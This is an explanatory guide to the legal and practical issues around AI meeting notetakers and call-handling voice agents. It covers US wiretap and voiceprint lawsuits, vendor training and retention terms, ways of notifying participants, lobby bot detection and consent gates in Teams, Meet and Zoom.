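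Courts applying the capability test have asked for more than a vendor's technical ability to read what passes through its servers. Almost any cloud service has that ability, so the test might otherwise turn every storage company into an eavesdropper and its customers into accomplices. In a 2023 ruling in *Yockey v. Salesforce*, the judge applied the test but found too little in the complaint to suggest that Salesforce could use a health provider's customer chats for its own purposes. The plaintiffs added details of how Salesforce trained its AI on such chats, and the case went ahead in 2024.

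A vendor's own terms can show that it may use call content for its own purposes. In *Gladstone v. Amazon Web Services* (2024), a Capital One customer sued over Amazon's call-centre software, whose terms let Amazon use call content to improve its AI. The federal court in Washington state found that the software had "capabilities beyond that of a mere tape recorder" and let the case continue.

Training matters so much because a vendor that trains on the conversations is likely to fail both tests. The results differ mainly when a vendor could reuse the data but doesn't.

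| What the vendor does | Extension test | Capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Trains its own models on conversations | Third party | Third party |
| Has terms that allow reuse, with no sign that it has happened | Probably a tool | Third party |
| Promises not to reuse conversations but could | Tool | Possibly a third party |
| Only stores conversations and cannot use them | Tool | Probably a tool |

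Federal trial judges decide most of these cases and don't have to follow one another's rulings, so two judges can disagree about whether the same vendor counts as an eavesdropper.

### Rulings on AI that handles phone calls

The rulings below all came on motions to dismiss, when a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. If a case survives this stage, the plaintiff can demand documents and testimony, but the claims are still unproven.

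The first suits were over call centres, and Saladrigas and colleagues call *Ambriz v. Google* the most notable of them. Google sells software that transcribes customer-service calls as they happen and suggests replies to the human agent. Callers to companies such as Verizon sued Google under section 631. Google pointed out that its terms barred it from training on its clients' data without the clients' permission. In February 2025, Judge Rita Lin adopted the capability test and let the case go ahead, because a promise not to use the calls didn't remove Google's ability to use them. Google would have had a much better chance under the extension test, so this ruling should worry vendors with good privacy terms more than any other.

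In Judge Illston's case, *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, the AI answered the phone itself. Eliza Taylor called a Domino's in Delano, California, and an automated voice thanked her for calling Domino's. She ordered a pizza and gave her name, address and credit card details. According to her complaint, nobody told her that the call had gone to the servers of ConverseNow, whose AI takes orders for more than a thousand stores in 43 states. She quoted ConverseNow's website, where the company credited "millions of live conversations each month" with improving its system.

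ConverseNow made three arguments that other voice-agent vendors are likely to repeat. First, it said it was an extension of Domino's. Judge Illston preferred the capability test, and she also noted that ConverseNow allegedly used the calls to improve its product, so Taylor would probably have succeeded under either test. Second, ConverseNow said it was a party to the call because Domino's had routed the call to it. The judge answered that Taylor thought she was talking to Domino's. Third, it said the complaint didn't show intent. The judge held that a plaintiff must show only that the vendor intended to intercept the call, not that it intended to reuse the data. ConverseNow had tailored its software to Domino's phone system, so the interception was unlikely to be accidental.

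The company also argued under section 632 that there is no privacy interest in "pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms". Judge Illston found that the card number and address were enough, at this stage, to make the call confidential. She denied the whole motion on August 11, 2025.

Three months later, a federal judge in San Diego reached the same result in *Valencia v. Invoca* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026, *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*). Invoca's software records calls to its business clients and turns them into searchable transcripts and dashboards, including reports on callers' mood. The judge acknowledged the split between the tests, adopted the capability test, and found that the plaintiffs had alleged both that Invoca could reuse the calls and that it had done so.

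*Lisota v. Heartland Dental* reached the opposite result in January 2026. RingCentral, a business phone company, transcribed and analysed calls to dental clinics that Heartland supported, allegedly without the callers' knowledge. The plaintiff sued in Illinois but brought only a federal claim. The federal Wiretap Act exempts interceptions by a provider of a communication service "in the ordinary course of its business". The judge found that listening to, transcribing and analysing calls were essential to the AI-powered phone service RingCentral sold.

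The plaintiff replied that RingCentral had purposes of its own. According to the litigation blog Inside Class Actions, the judge held that refining the AI with call data was "at minimum incidental" to providing the service, and that Heartland wasn't liable merely for using it. Judge Illston took a very different view of training, but she was applying a different statute. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the plaintiff could try again.

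*Lisota* may be of limited help to notetaking vendors. RingCentral ran the phone service that carried the calls, and Zoom could make a similar argument about its built-in assistant. But an outside bot joins a call carried by another company's service, so its vendor would first have to show that it provides a communication service. The exemption also does not protect a vendor sued under California's section 631, and Farley and Saladrigas expect plaintiffs to favour places where they can add a state claim.

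The plaintiffs in *Thele v. Google* alleged that Google had turned on Gemini AI features by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet, and that Gemini then analysed their private communications. In July 2026, the judge dismissed the suit for lack of standing, the requirement that anyone suing in federal court has suffered a real harm. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini accessed. They also couldn't ask for an injunction, because they could turn the features off. They have since amended their complaint.

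A person recorded by someone else's notetaker should find it easier to show standing to sue, because they can identify the call and have no setting to turn off.

### The Otter case

On February 24, 2025, Justin Brewer of San Jacinto, California, who had no Otter account, joined a Zoom meeting in which another participant was using Otter. He sued that August, and his lawyers set out the facts in Wilson, Connors and colleagues' *Class Action Complaint* (2025). Jasper and Michael Walker filed a separate suit over voiceprints in Illinois, according to Bloomberg Law's *Otter.ai Handed BIPA Class Suit Over Voice Print Collection* (2025). In October 2025, the court combined these and two other suits as *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation*.

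Brewer's lawyers set out to show that Otter was doing more than following an account holder's instructions. They allege that:

- Otter asks for permission only from the host, and only if the host has no Otter account. If the host has linked an account, the bot may join without anybody agreeing at the time.
- The email that would warn participants before a meeting is off by default.
- Only the host can turn the bot off during the meeting, whereas a rival product, Read.ai, lets anyone stop it.
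- The bot gives participants no link to Otter's privacy policy and doesn't tell them where their words are going.

Otter's privacy policy said that the company trains its AI on "de-identified audio recordings" and on transcripts, which "may contain Personal Information". Human staff review a recording only with explicit permission, such as when a user ticks a box while rating a transcript. The other people on the recording don't get that option.

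The complaint also challenges the de-identification. It cites a 2024 study in which researchers trained a model on de-identified clinical notes and could often tell which notes the model had learned from. The study gives reason to doubt de-identification in general, but it is weak evidence about Otter's own method.

In the combined suit, the plaintiffs added allegations about screenshots and voiceprints. ZwillGen groups their claims under wiretapping, unauthorised access to computers, Illinois voiceprint law, and California privacy and unfair-competition law. The firm thought the last group might be the hardest for Otter to defeat early, because those claims depend on what an ordinary person would expect.

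Otter had two main defences, according to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026). It said that it merely provides a service at the direction of the account holder or host, which is the extension argument, and that the plaintiffs had suffered no concrete injury. At the hearing on August 3, 2026, Judge Eumi K. Lee said she was "not persuaded" that the plaintiffs lacked standing (Miller, *Otter.ai faces skeptical US judge in bid to dismiss privacy litigation*, 2026). She ruled ten days later.

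The outcome was mixed, but the plaintiffs kept the claims that matter most to them. The table draws on MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) and a fuller account by the consultant O'Connell, *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability*.

| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Federal wiretapping | Goes ahead | Otter may have had a tortious purpose, which would override the account holder's consent |
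| California wiretapping | Goes ahead for every California plaintiff | Otter allegedly kept and used conversations for its own business |
| Illinois voiceprints | Goes ahead | The plaintiffs adequately alleged that Otter collected voiceprints |
| Federal and California computer access | Dismissed | The plaintiffs showed no loss of the kind these laws recognise |
| Invasion of privacy | Goes ahead only for a plaintiff who described a call with a medical provider | The others called their conversations "sensitive" without saying enough about them |

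Judge Lee let the plaintiffs rewrite most of the claims she dismissed.

According to Baird Holm, the judge found that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter.ai was a third-party eavesdropper, and let them proceed with the argument. Otter can still produce evidence about what it does with recordings, or show that particular people agreed. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) goes further than the ruling when it describes the court as "holding that Otter.ai was a third-party eavesdropper".

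According to all these accounts, her reasoning rests on Otter having used the conversations for its own purposes. That would satisfy either test, so the ruling doesn't settle how the law treats a notetaker whose vendor doesn't train on any conversations.

The ruling also makes some suits harder to bring. Clifford Chance reports that a plaintiff who claims a conversation was confidential has to describe its substance, and that calling it "private" or "sensitive" isn't enough. Taylor easily met that kind of requirement because she could point to her card number. Ben's complaint would be much stronger if it said that the six of them discussed an unannounced redundancy plan than if it said only that the meeting was confidential. But complaints are normally public, so he would have to reveal part of what he wanted to keep private.

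### Suits that courts have not yet decided

*Chamberlain v. Granola*, filed in the same federal court on July 30, 2026, tests the theory on device-side capture, where no bot joins the meeting. The plaintiff quotes Granola's marketing: "Other people in the room won't know it's there." Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026) argues that this makes Granola's position worse than Otter's, because nobody can consent by staying in a meeting with software they can't see. Writing the day before Judge Lee's ruling, the firm predicted that a loss for Otter would be a very bad sign for Granola.

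Granola says it doesn't save audio and that the data it trains on is anonymised, which helps its case. But saving no audio is a weak defence to a wiretapping claim, and Otter's promise to de-identify audio did not get the claims against it dismissed. Granola had not yet answered the complaint when Barnes & Thornburg wrote.

According to Bleicher and Landis, the caller in *Thompson v. SoundHound AI* rang a Chipotle and was told that the call "will be recorded". She alleges that nobody told her an AI company was taking the call, keeping her name and card details, and using them to improve its models. If that claim succeeds, a standard recording announcement won't be enough for a business with a voice agent. She quotes SoundHound's privacy policy as evidence that the company uses calls for its own purposes. She also left out any federal claim, probably to keep the case in California state court,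 where the rules on standing can be looser than those that defeated the first version of *Thele*.

Illinois's biometric law covers any private company that collects voiceprints, so a vendor can't defeat a claim by saying it was only the account holder's tool. In *Cruz v. Fireflies.AI*, filed in federal court in Illinois in December 2025, the plaintiff alleges that a notetaker's speaker recognition made voiceprints of participants who hadn't consented. A second suit against Fireflies is pending in California.

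Something like the capability test may be emerging for voiceprints too. In *Delgado v. Meta*, a federal court in California refused to decide a voiceprint case in Meta's favour before trial. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* concludes from the ruling that companies run a legal risk if they process voice data in a way that could identify people, even if they never use it that way.

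Patients have sued healthcare providers as well as vendors' corporate clients. Farley and Saladrigas describe two California suits, *Saucedo v. Sharp Healthcare* and *Stewart v. Kurien*, in which patients allege that AI tools recorded their medical visits without consent and that the AI-written notes falsely stated they had agreed.

### The vendors' best arguments

Under federal law, a vendor can rely on the account holder's consent unless the crime-tort exception applies. Barnes & Thornburg explains that in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and nearby states, the exception requires a criminal or tortious purpose separate from the interception itself. The Granola plaintiff relies partly on Granola's alleged breach of California's recording law, which is close to treating the recording itself as the separate wrong. In May 2026, a Los Angeles judge dismissed a federal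 wiretap claim in a website-tracking suit because the plaintiff had described no independent criminal or tortious purpose, according to Mealey's *Privacy Tester's Data-Sharing Suit Partially Dismissed By California Federal Judge* (2026).

Plaintiffs have a stronger argument that training is a separate wrong, because it happens after the meeting and benefits the vendor rather than the account holder. Judge Lee found that argument plausible. A vendor can still reply that it wanted to improve its software and did not intend to wrong anyone. It can add that conversion, one of the wrongs the Otter plaintiffs rely on, traditionally involves taking someone's property, and that it is far from obvious that people own what they say in a meeting.

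The objections to the capability test are also serious. Section 631 is a criminal law, and under this test Ana's exposure could depend on what her vendor's engineers are able to do, which she can't find out. The test also gives vendors less reason to promise not to train on conversations, since, as in *Ambriz*, the promise may not get them out of a lawsuit. The extension test rewards vendors that behave well, but the other people on the call have to trust a contract they have never seen, and only the vendor knows whether it is complying.

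A vendor with a visible bot can also argue that participants gave implied consent, though that argument is weaker when the vendor uses the recording for its own purposes. Brewer says he had no reason to suspect that Otter, rather than the account holder, would keep what he said.

### What to check in a vendor's terms

A buyer should read the training clause first. Vendors rarely call it that and usually refer instead to improving "products and services", similar to the language plaintiffs quoted against ConverseNow and Amazon. Morrison Foerster advises customers to sign a data processing agreement that restricts the use of recordings and transcripts to providing the notetaking service. Paul Hastings' *AI Transcription Tools* recommends banning training without explicit consent. A clause restricting the vendor's use of the data in these ways may decide the case under the extension test. It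 offers weaker protection under the capability test, but still gives a plaintiff much less to quote.

An opt-out in the settings is worse than a contract term, because somebody has to remember to use it. On Granola's business plan, each user has to turn training off for themselves, so if one colleague forgets, a meeting's transcript can end up in the training data. Users also have to opt out before their first meeting because, as Granola acknowledges, data can't be removed from a model once it has trained on it.

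Buyers should also compare the contract with the vendor's advertising. Farley and Saladrigas warn that plaintiffs' lawyers search vendors' websites for claims about training and analytics, and use published customer lists to find future defendants. A vendor is a bad choice if its contract promises privacy but its home page advertises a self-improving system.

A fixed retention period in days is better than open-ended wording like Otter's. The buyer also needs to know what happens to its data when it stops using the service. Barnes & Thornburg says that when a company's IT staff revoke Otter's access, Otter doesn't delete what it has already captured. A vendor that keeps no audio and deletes transcripts quickly has less to reuse, which should help it under the capability test, although none of the rulings described here was decided on that basis.

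Some vendors' terms make the account holder responsible for consent. Otter tells account holders to make sure they have "the necessary permissions" from co-workers, friends and others, and Granola says that customers "remain responsible for determining what notice or consent is required". This makes some sense, since the account holder knows who the participants are and can speak to them. But the clause binds only the vendor and its customer, so it doesn't take away Ben's right to sue either of them. Plaintiffs also use it as evidence that the vendor knew other people hadn't consented.

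O'Connell, who advises wealth management firms, points out that a SOC 2 report, a common certificate of a vendor's security controls, doesn't cover how a tool gets consent from people without accounts. He suggests checking consent separately when vetting vendors and asking what the contract provides if the vendor's consent process fails. Saladrigas and colleagues add that buyers should check the indemnity clause, which determines who pays if a participant sues, and any cap on the vendor's liability.

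ZwillGen advises vendors that a product that depends on other people's consent should either ask for it or not run until someone has, and this is a good test for buyers too. If a product does neither, the buyer becomes responsible for asking everyone who joins each meeting, and should decide who will do this before anyone installs the software.

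## Showing people that an AI is present before it starts listening

Even if the vendor has good terms, somebody has to give notice, which means telling people that an AI is present and what it does, without asking for a reply. Each of the eight usual places to do this misses somebody. On the example call, a banner would reach Ben on video but not Eve on the phone. A sentence spoken at the start would reach both, but not Farid, who joins twenty minutes later.

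### Where to tell people

| Place | When it reaches people | Who is likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar invitation | Hours or days before | People who join through a forwarded link or never reopen the invitation |
| Email | Often minutes before | The same people, and anyone still in another meeting |
| Pre-join screen | While joining | Phone callers; people sharing a room, except whoever starts the call; anyone who joins before the AI is on |
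| Lobby | When a bot asks to enter | Everyone except those who can admit guests |
| Roster name | Throughout | Phone callers; people sharing a room's screen, unless someone opens the list |
| On-screen banner | When the AI starts | Phone callers; late arrivals, if it has gone; people who have hidden it |
| Chat message | Often minutes after the AI starts | Phone callers; people sharing a room's screen; some late arrivals |
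| Spoken announcement | When someone makes it | Late arrivals; anyone whose sound is off |

The invitation is the best place for detail because people can read it in their own time, it can link to the fuller information European law requires, and it leaves time to object. According to Google's *Enable 'take notes for me' in Calendar, ahead of your meeting* (2025), organisers of Google Meet calls can switch on AI notes from the calendar event. They can mention the notes in the invitation at the same time. A guest who brings a notetaker usually can't edit the invitation. In UW-Madison's *Invite Zoom AI (formerly AI Companion) to Join Third-Party Meetings*, the university's IT staff ask such guests to tell the host.

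Those instructions cover a version of Zoom's assistant that joins Teams and Google Meet calls as an outside bot. According to Columbia College's *Inviting Zoom AI Companion to Third-Party Meetings*, the bot's owner can have Zoom email either all invitees or only the host about ten minutes before the call. If only the host gets the email, the others depend on the host to tell them. Even an unexpected email can help. *An Uninvited Guest* (Vosburg, 2026) describes a case at Carleton College in which Otter joined a faculty member's Google Meet without an invitation, and the faculty member would not have known without an email.

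The pre-join screen works well for late arrivals like Farid, who would see the notice before he could speak. Google's *New user controls for Take notes for me* (2026) announced a more prominent notice on Meet's pre-join screen, which Google calls the green room. Eligible users can also turn off the notes and transcription there before the call starts. Since November 2026, administrators have been able to add a short custom message with a link, according to Releasebot's *Google Meet Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of product announcements. The message is off by default. Administrators who turn it on can show it always, or only when AI notes, transcription or recording are running. The second option is risky, because if the host starts the notes five minutes into the call, everyone who arrived on time will have joined without seeing the message.

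An AI's name in the participant list is useful mainly because it can identify the person responsible for it. For example, Zoom's bot appears in Teams as "Zoom AI Companion for Christi", and its video tile shows that it is transcribing. People watching a shared screen in a meeting room may see the tile but are unlikely to see the participant list.

Banners vary between organisations and devices, and some participants may not see one. Organisations can add their own text and privacy link to the Teams recording and transcription banner, next to the name of whoever started it. Microsoft's *IT admins will be able to customize recording and transcription notifications* (2025) gives a limit of 200 characters for the text in each language. When Microsoft extended the feature to one-to-one calls in August 2026, the mobile app still didn't support it, according to Microsoft's *Custom recording and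 transcription notifications now available for 1:1 calls* (2026). The shared equipment in a Teams meeting room shows a banner when a compliance recording starts, according to Luware's *Microsoft Teams Recording Announcement Behaviour*, but someone who walks in later may not see it.

In Zoom meetings, participants get a notification and a disclaimer when the AI summary starts, according to The New School's *How to Use Meeting Summary with AI Companion*. The host doesn't see the disclaimer, so a host who wants to know what it says has to ask a guest. Since August, Google (2026) has warned people who start presenting in Meet while AI notes are on that Gemini, its AI model, may take screenshots. The warning goes to the presenter, so a colleague whose salary is on the slide may not know it could be captured.

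Chat messages announcing an AI tend to arrive after it has started listening. Granola usually posts its automatic message in Google Meet one to two minutes into the meeting, once transcription has started and at least one other person has joined. The UW-Madison staff say Zoom's bot posts its message a few minutes after joining. Florida requires prior consent, so neither message would cover the opening minutes there.

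Granola's message also requires the meeting to be the active tab in the user's browser window, and it can't stay pinned if the organisation uses Google's continuous chat. Granola sends a reminder if someone joins a few minutes late, but latecomers on mobile may not see a pinned message, and those from outside the organisation may not see the chat message at all. If several colleagues are using Granola, it posts one message with a link to a live list of who is transcribing, which is more useful than several identical messages.

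Phone callers need to hear the notice. In Teams, they hear an announcement when Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, starts or stops processing their audio without a transcript, according to Microsoft's *Copilot PSTN audio announcements* (2026). Callers who dial in later hear it as they join. An existing announcement covers calls with a transcript. On Zoom's phone service, a voice announces when the private notetaker My Notes starts and stops transcribing, but not when the user pauses it, according to Zoom's *My Notes*. These announcements cover the platforms' own AI, so an outside notetaker like Ana's needs a separate one. The simplest way is for Ana to tell callers about it.

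### What a useful notice contains

People deciding how freely to speak need to know who brought the AI, what it captures, who will receive the result, how long the vendor keeps it, whether anyone trains models on it, and how to object.

The person who brought the AI is usually the one who can switch it off. The AI may capture screenshots and the meeting chat as well as speech, which is much more than the word "notes" suggests.

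A host can easily be wrong about who will receive an AI's notes, because that depends on settings the host may never have opened. In January, Google made invited guests in the host's organisation the default recipients of Meet's notes (Google, 2026). If Ana were using Meet and Ben worked elsewhere, he would appear in the notes but wouldn't receive them by default. Meet also began posting summaries in the meeting's chat in October, unless the host limits the notes to hosts and co-hosts. Anyone who can read that chat may see the summary, including colleagues who missed the meeting.

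The notice should give the retention period as a number, such as the maximum of 150 days for Zoom's summaries at UW-Madison. It should also disclose whether the conversation may be used to train AI, because people are unlikely to find out otherwise. Jackson (2025), in *Otter.ai Accused of Recording Meeting Participants Without Their Knowledge*, points out that even participants who knew Otter was recording would have had to read its privacy policy to learn that it might train its AI on the conversation. The notice should offer a private way to object as well as a public one, since few people want to be the only one to complain in front of a manager.

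Ready-made notices often leave much of this out. Granola's standard chat message gives the product's name and says the sender is using it "to transcribe and take notes". It doesn't mention the recipients, the retention period, training or how to object. A disclaimer that Quinnipiac University provides for Zoom meetings begins by saying they "may utilize" AI to write a summary. That wording is accurate for every meeting, but it doesn't tell participants whether the AI is on in theirs.

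Ana could say this before switching on her bot, with the real product's name and terms:

> This is Ana, and I'd like to switch on ExampleNotes, an AI notetaker. It will record our voices and write a transcript and summary. All six of us will get the summary. ExampleNotes deletes everything after 30 days and doesn't use it to train AI. If you object, you can say so now or message me.

The notice takes about twenty seconds to read aloud, and Ana can also paste it into the invitation and the chat. She can promise deletion and no training only if she has checked the vendor's terms. If the vendor trains on conversations, she should say so. At about 280 characters, the notice exceeds the 200-character limit for custom text in a Teams banner. Teams already shows who started the recording and a privacy link, so an organisation should use the custom text to state the recipients, the retention period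 and whether the vendor trains on conversations.

### Detecting outside bots in the lobby

Microsoft has spent much of 2026 adding a warning to Teams about bots that hosts didn't invite. Teams analyses technical and behavioural signals as each participant joins, and holds suspected bots in the lobby even if the meeting lets everyone else straight in. The organiser, or a presenter if the settings allow it, must then admit the bot deliberately, according to Microsoft's *Manage external bots and their access to meetings hosted in your organization*. Topedia's *Meeting Bot Detection in Microsoft Teams* reports that the lobby presents the bot as a threat and requires a second confirmation, and that the bot keeps an "unverified" label after it enters.

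Microsoft began the general release of external bot detection for Teams meetings in early June and repeatedly postponed its completion, finally to the end of October, according to Microsoft's *Identify external bots joining your Teams meetings* (2026). Detection is on by default for every organisation, but administrators can turn it off. They can also block detected bots. That option is off by default, and Microsoft planned to finish releasing it by the end of November, according to *Admin policy to automatically block identified external meeting bots from joining meetings* (2026).

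Microsoft admits that Teams misses some bots and sometimes mistakes people for bots. If it mislabels a person, the organiser can select "This is not a bot". Microsoft calls the detection highly accurate but gives no error rate, so an organiser can't know how far to trust a lobby that shows no bots. Detection also doesn't work in webinars or town halls, or on bots that the host's own organisation runs.

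Lobby detection also warns only the people who control the lobby. If Ana's call were on Teams, Teams might warn Ana about her own bot. She would admit it, and Chloe and Dieter would know no more than before. Detection helps the host catch a bot that a guest brings or that joins because of a forgotten calendar setting, but the host still has to tell everyone else. Microsoft recommends that only organisers and co-organisers be able to admit people, so that a presenter can't let a bot in without the organiser knowing.

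Google Meet's screening is less specific. Since March, Google (2026) has shown hosts requests to join in two queues, the second for connections that are more likely to need "a closer look". The default action for the second queue is to deny entry. Google's announcement doesn't mention bots, though UC Today's *Google Meet Launches Update to Better Screen Suspicious Bots* treats the change as a defence against them. The change applies to personal and business accounts, and administrators can't switch it off. Hosts can override the suggestion and admit a whole queue at once, so a host in a hurry could let in a bot along with real guests.

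Sign-in rules involve less guesswork. Zoom meetings at the University of Texas at Austin require participants to sign in and don't admit outside accounts by default, which also keeps out bots, according to the university's *UT Zoom and AI*. If a host relaxes the rule, a bot such as OtterPilot may appear in the waiting room. But the default rule would also exclude Ben, Chloe and the others if they worked elsewhere, so it suits internal meetings much better than client calls.

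### Notes that start automatically

These controls make it harder for outside notetakers to join unnoticed, but Google has made it easier for its own notetaker to start without anyone in the meeting turning it on. Previously, administrators could set Meet to take notes automatically in all meetings or none. In July, Google (2026) announced a third option, which starts notes automatically only in meetings of three or more people.

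The new option is on by default for Business Standard and Business Plus customers. It is off by default for Enterprise Standard, Enterprise Plus and Frontline Plus, and for schools with the Google AI Pro for Education add-on. It began to affect meetings on September 29, 2026, after a short delay. Users can override their administrator's default in their Meet settings. Organisations that tested the feature early may already have it on.

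A host at a small company may open a four-person Google Meet call and find the AI taking notes because nobody changed a setting. The host is best placed to explain the AI, but may be as surprised as the guests. Meet notifies the participants, and Google asks anyone who turns on the notes to tell everyone, but a host who never turned them on has little reason to read that advice. Hosts on the Business plans should check their setting now, and look at the pre-join screen before each call with outsiders. They can turn the notes off there if the call hasn't started.

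### When no bot joins

Lobby detection works only on software that asks to join the meeting. Recording on a participant's own device doesn't involve joining, so Teams has no signals to analyse and the host can't refuse it. The host's platform usually can't see what else is running on a guest's computer, and no meeting software can detect a phone recording on the desk beside it.

When someone uses Zoom's My Notes in a Zoom meeting, other participants can see that it is on, and the host can stop transcription for everyone or for one person. In a Teams or Google Meet call, My Notes captures the conversation on the user's device instead. Zoom gives the other participants no indicator, and the host can't stop it. The software can also prompt the user to start a note when it detects that the microphone is active. Zoom reminds users to follow the law, which it says may include telling all participants.

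Muting doesn't stop My Notes on these calls either. If its user mutes themselves in Teams and says something to a person beside them, the microphone may still pick it up and the software may transcribe it. That person may not be in the meeting, in which case a notice to the participants wouldn't reach them. This doesn't happen in Zoom's own meetings, because there the software transcribes the meeting's audio instead of the computer's.

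Since August, Google has let people start AI notes for in-person meetings from a phone or laptop (Google, 2026). A meeting room has no participant list or banner to show that an AI is present, so whoever starts the notes has to tell everyone else.

With tools that capture a meeting on the user's device, the user's own announcement is the main safeguard, and the model notice works just as well without a bot. Optional features such as Granola's chat message and video watermark can add to it. The watermark appears while transcription is running, so people who arrive late can see it, but phone callers can't. The user first has to select Granola's camera in each meeting app. According to Granola, if the user turns the camera off mid-call, transcription can continue as long as Granola has already shown the watermark or sent a message in that meeting. Someone who joins after the camera is off may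 see no watermark.

According to Granola, only administrators on the Enterprise plan can enforce these features across a workspace. In Google Meet, the enforced chat message also requires a browser extension. Administrators can install it automatically in Chrome, but users of other supported browsers may have to install it themselves. These limits are relevant to the suit against Granola because the people most likely to record without saying so are also the least likely to turn on an optional warning.

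Company policy can go further. Northwestern University's *Zoom AI Companion for Meetings and Risks of Third-Party AI Bots* gives examples of notetakers that staff should not use, including Fireflies.ai and Fathom. A policy that bans only "bots" may leave employees thinking that an app on their own laptop is fine, so it is better to cover any software that records or transcribes other people and to require notice whichever product an employee uses. Administrators can support the rule with settings. Zoom lets them limit My Notes to Zoom meetings, or to Zoom and in-person meetings. Meet administrators can require participants' explicit consent before AI notes are taken, according to Google's *Manage participant consent for Meet features*, but that setting doesn't control a separate app on a guest's computer.

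A company's policy also doesn't bind outside guests, so Ana's employer has no say over an app on Dieter's laptop. After giving her own notice, Ana should therefore ask whether anyone else is recording or using AI to take notes. A guest can still lie, but one who forgot an app was running can say so or switch it off.

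## Asking for agreement and handling a refusal

Suppose Ana reads out her notice and nobody objects. In much of the United States, staying on the call may then count as consent. But Ana will have little evidence of agreement if someone complains later, and unless she asks, she can't tell whether Ben agreed or just didn't want to hold up the meeting.

### Notice, consent prompt or consent gate

A consent prompt asks each person for a yes or a no. A consent gate also stops people from joining or speaking until they say yes. Cisco's *Require explicit consent before meeting attendees are recorded* makes a similar distinction for Webex meetings, where "explicit" consent needs an answer and "implicit" consent is only a message or an announcement.

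| Method | What it proves | What it costs | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The information was there to see or hear | A few seconds | Routine meetings where one-party consent applies to everyone; events open to the public |
| Consent prompt | Each person answered | A minute or so, and some awkwardness | Small meetings that include clients or people from all-party states |
| Consent gate | Each person with a screen clicked yes before speaking | An interruption, and the silence or absence of anyone who refuses | Large or frequent meetings where nobody can check every answer |

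A consent prompt that people must accept before joining produces a better record than a spoken question. But accepting it is weaker evidence that they were willing, because they couldn't take part otherwise. None of these methods replaces the lawful basis that a European employer needs.

Some designers treat notice as consent. The *Jarvis* prototype follows what it describes as the norm for AI notetakers: "disclosing the agent and joining the meeting is how a participant consents". This approach works only for participants who are free to stay away.

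Google's newest indicator also notifies participants without prompting them to agree. According to Gangwar (2026), in *Google Meet combines recording, transcript, and note alerts into one badge*, Meet on the web is replacing three separate badges with one labelled "Capturing". People have to hover over it to learn whether Meet is recording video, transcribing or writing AI notes.

Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *All of the White People Went First*, interviewed 22 professionals about video meetings and concluded that hosts rarely ask for consent to record. One interviewee remembered being asked only once, when the host had each person in turn say yes aloud, including people who were muted with their cameras off, and she found it awkward. The software company WorkClaw reports on its blog that, among workers who had encountered an AI notetaker, 25.1% said the bot simply appeared and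 36.5% said hosts asked only sometimes. Because these figures come from a vendor, they are a rough guide at best.

Hosts may also fear that asking will spoil the mood. In *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 17 researchers conducted practice interviews while an AI suggested questions. Participants thought they ought to disclose the AI but worried that doing so would damage trust. A member of the study team played the interviewee, so the findings don't show whether a real interviewee would have minded.

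Ana can avoid most of the awkwardness by asking before the call. She could send the notice from the previous section with this request:

> I'd like to use ExampleNotes on Thursday's call. The details are below. Please reply only to me with a yes or no by Wednesday. If anyone says no, I'll take the notes myself and won't mention who objected.

Private replies matter because, in an open chat, five yeses and one missing reply would identify the objector. They also let Eve answer without anyone listening, and they give Ana a dated record. The Ethics Centre, an Australian non-profit, points out that a host may need a lasting record of consent before making even a temporary recording.

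If Ana has to ask aloud, she can't record people agreeing, because she needs their agreement before she starts recording. She can ask everyone first, start the bot, and then say on the recording that everyone has agreed, pausing long enough for anyone to correct her. *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* (Seymour, Coté and Such, 2023) discusses the voice assistant Alexa, which gives people eight seconds to answer a spoken request for their data. Earlier research had criticised that limit as time pressure that makes consent less free. A host who asks "any objections?" and carries on after two seconds gives people much less time.

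### How the consent gate in Teams works

Since 2023, Microsoft has offered a setting that requires consent for Teams recordings. Microsoft (2024) extended it to Copilot, including Copilot without a transcript, and Microsoft added group calls and unscheduled meetings later that year. Microsoft's *New policy setting to require explicit consent for recording and transcription* (2025) announced the same setting for one-to-one calls in the Windows and Mac apps, with the release due to finish in late April 2026.

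The gate works like this in a meeting, according to the University System of New Hampshire's *Teams Meetings* and Topedia's *Explicit recording consent for VoIP calls in Microsoft Teams* (2026):

1. An administrator turns the policy on for everyone or for particular users. It is off by default.
2. Someone starts a recording or transcript. Teams warns them that it needs the other participants' consent, and counts them as having given their own.
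3. Teams mutes everyone else and turns off their cameras and screen sharing.
4. When a participant tries to unmute, turn on their camera or share something, Teams asks them to choose yes or no.
5. After a yes, Teams gives back the microphone, camera and sharing. After a no, the person can still watch and listen.

If the meeting records automatically, participants arrive muted and with their cameras off. Someone who only listens never has to answer.

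Teams keeps participants' answers to its consent request. At first, it stored them in the meeting's attendance report, so an organisation that blocked those reports couldn't track consent, according to Office 365 for IT Pros (2023). Since 2024, the audit logs have held consent data whether or not attendance reports are on, according to Microsoft (2024). An entry is good evidence that someone using a particular account clicked yes, but poor evidence that they knew who would get the transcript or how long the company would keep it, unless the organisation's notice told them.

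The gate is disruptive if it appears mid-conversation. If Ana's call were on Teams and she started recording while Dieter was speaking, Teams would mute him. Hosts who use the gate should start the recording before anyone says anything important.

The gate doesn't cover outside tools, so a company could have a complete log of consent to its Copilot summary but no information about a bot like Ana's that recorded the same call.

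### Phone callers and meeting rooms

Software can't show a pop-up to someone on an ordinary phone, so Microsoft originally assumed that phone callers consented. In 2023, Teams logged the consent of phone callers and Teams meeting rooms as "auto consent" or "not applicable". In one-to-one calls, Microsoft still consents automatically for the person on the phone, but it promises that a later release will ask them explicitly.

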